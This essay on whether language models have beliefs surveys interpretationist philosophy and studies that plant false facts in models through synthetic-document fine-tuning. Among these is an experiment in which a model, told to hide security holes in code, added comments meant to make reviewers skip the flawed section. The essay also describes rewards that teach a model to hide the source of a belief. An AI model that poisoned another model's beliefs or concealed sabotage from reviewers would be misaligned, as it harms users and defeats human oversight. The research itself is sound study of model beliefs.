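The study bears most directly on interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions can be predicted sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. By this standard, the strongest models have beliefs about kidney disease and werewolves. The weakest are harder to classify, because nobody has said how accurate the predictions must be. An interpretationist could treat them as in-between cases, as Schwitzgebel treats Ben.

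In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the dispute into whether models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that models do represent the world, and argue that language models meet five conditions taken from philosophical theories. The internal states must carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

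Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is the Othello network. A probe of its activations got only 1.7% of the squares wrong, but the probe might have done this by extracting the moves from the activations and computing the board from them. When researchers altered the activations, the network's moves changed, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider strong evidence against this possibility. The researchers also left one of the game's four opening moves out of the training data, and the network played equally well in games that began with it, so it can't have memorised those games.

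Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents make plans, test their work and revise it when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But their goals come from a user's prompt, and each session starts without any memory of the last. Murray Shanahan and others have also pointed out that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the most serious threat, because it makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by whatever means are available.

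Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. The second reply needs independent evidence of the goal, because if we can call every inconsistency a lie, no output can count against attributing the belief to the model.

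The results on thresholds address Shanahan's worry more directly, since they show that wording affects the strongest models much less than weaker ones. But Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, with matched prompts. A model could pass these tests and still change its behaviour when a user flatters it or asks it to play a role.

### Whether prediction is enough

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital risk calculator, for example, might turn a patient's details into a score and compare the score with thirteen thresholds. That single score would predict its decisions perfectly, but few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill.

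*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the same problem using thermometers as the example. Interpretationists such as Dennett reply that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. We have the calculator's formula, so calling its score a belief adds nothing to the explanation. Nobody can in practice predict a language model's vote in Werewolf by working through its billions of weights, but its inferred degree of belief predicts the vote quite well.

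This reply makes belief depend partly on which other explanations are available. If someone found a short formula for a model's votes, the case for calling its number a belief would weaken, even though the model had not changed. An interpretationist could answer that a simple enough formula for human behaviour would also make talk of human beliefs less useful.

The sceptic may also object that successful prediction doesn't reveal an inner state. Interpretationists agree, but they don't claim that a belief is a particular inner state. Representationalists do, and the study gives them a better way to look for one. Researchers could train a probe to predict the number inferred from a model's choices, which would reflect the model's mistakes, instead of training it on whether statements are true. If altering the activations that the probe reads then shifted all sixteen answers together, that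 would be good evidence of a state that fills the role of a belief.

Other sceptics doubt that the outputs mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "60%" has not reported a probability. Interpretationists could still use the pattern in its outputs, which is all they need, but they would have to justify reading "Choice: A" as a decision to screen someone.

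A milder view compares language models to printing presses, which pass on information without creating new content. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this view up to a point in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, but also raise a challenge to it. In its defense, they argue that even new text can inherit its meaning from what people wrote. On this view, a model's coherence might also be inherited from human authors. This is easy to accept when the topic is the capital of Australia, which many people have written about, but harder when it is a suspicion about Jamie in a Werewolf game between language models.

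### Model, conversation or persona

If there is a belief about Jamie, it could belong to the trained model, to one conversation with it, or to a persona it adopts. In the main study, each of the 16 prompts included the whole case and began a new conversation. If beliefs belong to conversations, the hidden number summarises 16 separate beliefs. For the strongest models these beliefs largely agree, presumably because the conversations share the same weights and the same information about the case. The experiment with shared reasoning shows that a view can also develop within a single conversation.

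Goldstein and Levinstein consider an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a system has a belief only if it can change that belief in response to strong evidence against it. A model can take account of new evidence within a conversation, but nothing a user says changes what its weights store. If Helton is right, models could have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones, and a model's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia would exist only while the model was using it in a conversation. This is odd because lasting beliefs of that kind are the ones models seem most clearly to have.

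Whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to a single conversation may depend on the belief. A model will name Canberra as Australia's capital in almost any conversation, so it makes sense to attribute that belief to the trained model. Its suspicion of Jamie depends on a particular transcript and line of reasoning, and it may reach a different view in another conversation, much as two people with the same education can disagree about a case.

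Smolin and Wilder mention personas but do not compare them. A researcher could do this by giving a model the same prompts while it plays a cautious doctor and then a gambler. If the two characters stated similar probabilities but the gambler accepted more bets, they would share a belief and differ in what they wanted. If each character's decisions fitted the probabilities it stated but not those the other stated, an interpretationist would have reason to count two believers sharing one set of weights.

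## Beliefs planted by training

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's beliefs to check a probe against, but researchers can try to plant a belief. They have one language model write thousands of documents as if a false claim were common knowledge. Then they fine-tune a second model on these documents, meaning they train it further the same way it first learned from ordinary text. This technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

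In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to try to make Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models believe, among other things, that cakes should bake at 450°F and that the batter needs frozen butter. (The usual advice is 350°F and butter at room temperature.) Developers also use the technique for other purposes. In 2026, Anthropic reported training Claude on synthetic documents that fit Claude's constitution, the text that sets out how it should behave.

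### From a description to a test question

Wang and colleagues started with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and had a language model extract the key facts from it. For each fact, the model listed kinds of document that might mention it, planned particular documents, wrote them and revised them to remove inconsistencies. The researchers usually trained on 40,000 documents. Unlike someone who edits a single fact, they did not have to choose where in the weights the claim should go.

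Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, planted the same claim about cakes. One version of their training used conversations instead of documents. In an example conversation, someone planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on baking temperatures. The reply calls 450°F the definitive setting and says it produces a dark crust and an even rise.

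After the training, researchers question the model as they would an ordinary chatbot. Wang and colleagues used tests like the first three below, and Slocum and colleagues added the last three.

| Test | Example for the claim about cakes |
|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Is the right temperature 350°F or 450°F? |
| Open question | How hot should the oven be? |
| Comparison of two accounts | Here are two descriptions of how to bake a cake. Which is more likely to be true? |
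| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Indirect consequence | What heat precautions does a commercial bakery need? |
| Rough estimate | How much does a bakery spend on maintaining its equipment? |

The last question doesn't mention temperature, but hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, so a model that had absorbed the claim should give a higher figure.

Wang and colleagues found that the models accepted a wide range of false claims but not the most implausible ones. In the hardest test, models saw a true account and a false one and had to say which was true. They chose the false account less often as the claims became less plausible. One false claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. Haiku used this law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the correct law when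 it saw both described.

### Three measures of depth

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model merely repeats a planted claim or uses it like the rest of its knowledge. They measured whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as things learned in ordinary training. Dispositionalists would look mainly at the first two measures, while representationalists would also want the third.

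They planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three techniques. The first put the claim in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts that Claude wrote for each claim. The second, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One claim was that traders unconsciously set their orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The description credits this discovery to a Dr Elena Marconi. In one test, a user asked whether a master's course in finance should add more psychology or concentrate on quantitative methods, without mentioning Fibonacci. The model trained on the documents recommended psychology and cited Marconi's research. The prompted model gave almost the same answer. The edited model gave the case for each side and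 didn't mention the claim.

This was typical of the results on related tasks, where prompting and document training both did well and editing did poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because its designers built it to replace one short association with another. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into many such replacements, and found it difficult to keep them short without losing the connections between them.

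The researchers also challenged the models. They told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model that it was true.

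Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3 32B, trained on the claim about cakes, noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice and then settled on 450°F. Across the claims that Slocum and colleagues tested this way, the model changed its position during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. They say this may be because developers haven't trained models to use reasoning to question what they already believe.

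Contrary evidence from a web search considerably weakened belief in the planted claims. But false evidence from a search moved the original model, which had known the truth, about as much in the other direction. So a planted belief that changes after a search isn't necessarily an especially weak one.

### Which claims took hold

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how much they conflicted with what the model already knew. In a separate experiment, they trained a strict probe, described below, to pick out planted falsehoods.

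| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed all of them |
| An earlier event | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept | Detected them |
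| A flagrant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected them |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was often that the event hadn't happened. The original model already tended to find that version more plausible, so the training didn't have to change much.

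The probability a model assigned to a false answer before training predicted how firmly it would hold the claim afterwards, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Across sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it applied the claim much less in indirect tasks. They would have missed this difference if they had asked only direct questions.

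### A known answer for checking probes

A model's beliefs mostly match the truth on the ordinary facts that researchers use to train probes, but not on a falsehood planted by training. A probe that detected only truth would classify "Cakes bake at 450°F" as false both before and after that training, while one that detected the model's belief should change its classification from false to true.

Wang and colleagues trained a probe on correct and incorrect Spanish translations. It also worked on statements about cities and numbers, with an average accuracy of 95%. In the fine-tuned models, it classified many of the planted claims as true and many of the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues got similar results with a different probe, except on the most obviously false claims. These results are good evidence that such probes respond to something about the model and not only to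 the facts.

But what the probes detect may not be belief. After a model is trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F, the claim has also appeared often in its training data, so a probe that detected what people commonly say would also change its classification. The probes in Slocum and colleagues' experiments also classified many claims as true when they appeared only in the prompt, although the prompted models often gave them up when challenged. Perhaps the probes detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, which may differ from what it would maintain in another.

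This check is also somewhat circular. The experimenters know what the documents said, but they need another test to know whether the model came to believe it. If a probe classifies the inverse cube law as false, either the probe or the planting has failed. Behavioural tests can help decide which, but only if they agree with one another, and the tests for gravity disagree.

The strict probe tested whether planted falsehoods differ from genuine knowledge at all. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 items and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each item. Because some of the planted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims had come from synthetic documents.

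The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but this doesn't show that the model disbelieved them. The researchers found that the probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages, which may have helped the probe detect the false claims. A person can likewise believe a fact while remembering that it seemed odd when they learned it.

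### A measure that becomes a target

Training a new model for each claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model, a version of Qwen3 8B, to believe any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They put a matching claim before each training document. For example, the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared came before a wistful article about its loss. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

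A reply counted only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. On some harder tests, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on one claim each. It did worse when a question stated the truth or the user pushed back.

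Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt in its answer or written reasoning. Its scores rose on most tests, but the two researchers warn that the scores had become harder to trust. Suppose 60 of 100 replies use the claim as the model's own knowledge and 40 use it while citing the prompt. Training that only stops the citations would raise the score from 60 to 100 without changing the model's beliefs.

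They therefore used another measure that played no part in the reward. A Jacobian lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model processed an answer. To check the tool, they tested it on models with one planted claim. The words appeared when these models processed other false claims, but not the planted one. The words were also largely absent in the model trained to believe the prompt, both before and after the rewards.

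This is encouraging, but a model that doesn't register a claim as false may still not have accepted it as true. Sutradhar and Roger also don't claim that a model believes planted statements about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, because they measured only behaviour in those cases.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* partly replicates the 2025 results but is more sceptical of the measures. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs, so researchers should choose a measure according to which tendency they care about. Dispositionalists could agree with most of this and add that the same is often true of people.

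### How a planted claim may differ from an ordinary one

Models trained only on documents about one claim tend to bring it up where it doesn't belong. After learning false trial results for a drug called Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug when someone asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. Slocum and colleagues could reduce this tendency but not eliminate it by adding ordinary web pages to the training data and by starting each synthetic document with a short marker that the model wasn't trained to predict.

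Planting a claim can also affect judgments about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names, including invented ones such as "orrenite", belonged to something real or fictional. Models with a single planted claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

The training also has little in common with how people weigh testimony. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models still came to believe all but the most flagrant claims about as firmly as they did without the notice. Yet when asked directly about such a document, they recognised that it was false. Making the sources look more or less credible also had little effect.

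Instructions to pretend made much more difference. In one experiment, the model was trained on conversations in which it had been told that the claims were false and that it must pretend otherwise. It learned to assert the claims under that instruction, but didn't treat them as true without it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

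A model may act on a claim that its training documents called false. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3 32B on documents which said that a claim was false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true when this was harmless, and much less when it would have hurt the user. It may have learned how a character called Qwen3 behaves rather than anything about the subject of the claim.

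### Saying it and acting on it

A model with a shallowly planted claim can resemble a person who says something but doesn't act on it. Schwitzgebel's Juliet says that all races are equally intelligent but treats her students as if they weren't. Similarly, the model trained on paraphrases gives the answer it was trained to give when asked directly, but often fails to use it elsewhere.

Juliet's behaviour has a source separate from her considered opinion, such as a prejudice that conflicts with it. The model may have no such conflict and may just lack the connections between a baking temperature and a bakery's repair bills. Juliet might also say what she does because she wants to be fair or to seem fair, while the model's training is enough to explain its answer.

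Reflection also tends to affect Juliet and the model differently. If Juliet thinks harder about the evidence, she will presumably defend what she says with more conviction. Careful comparison makes the model reject a flagrantly false planted claim, even if it has just used the claim in a calculation.

Wang and colleagues found a clear case of a model that used a claim without accepting it. They planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed the model to hide security holes in the programs it wrote. It sometimes added such comments to its code, although it almost always rejected the claim when it compared the two accounts. (Putting the claim in the prompt also produced the comments, so the training wasn't needed for this.)

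These models resemble Ben more than Juliet. Ben drives to the closed bridge but realizes his mistake as soon as someone mentions the bridge. However, he recalls recent news that an old habit had displaced, whereas the model returns to what it learned first, which recent training had displaced. A reminder also has a less lasting effect on the model. Choosing the right law of gravity doesn't change its weights, so it may use the cube law again in a new conversation.
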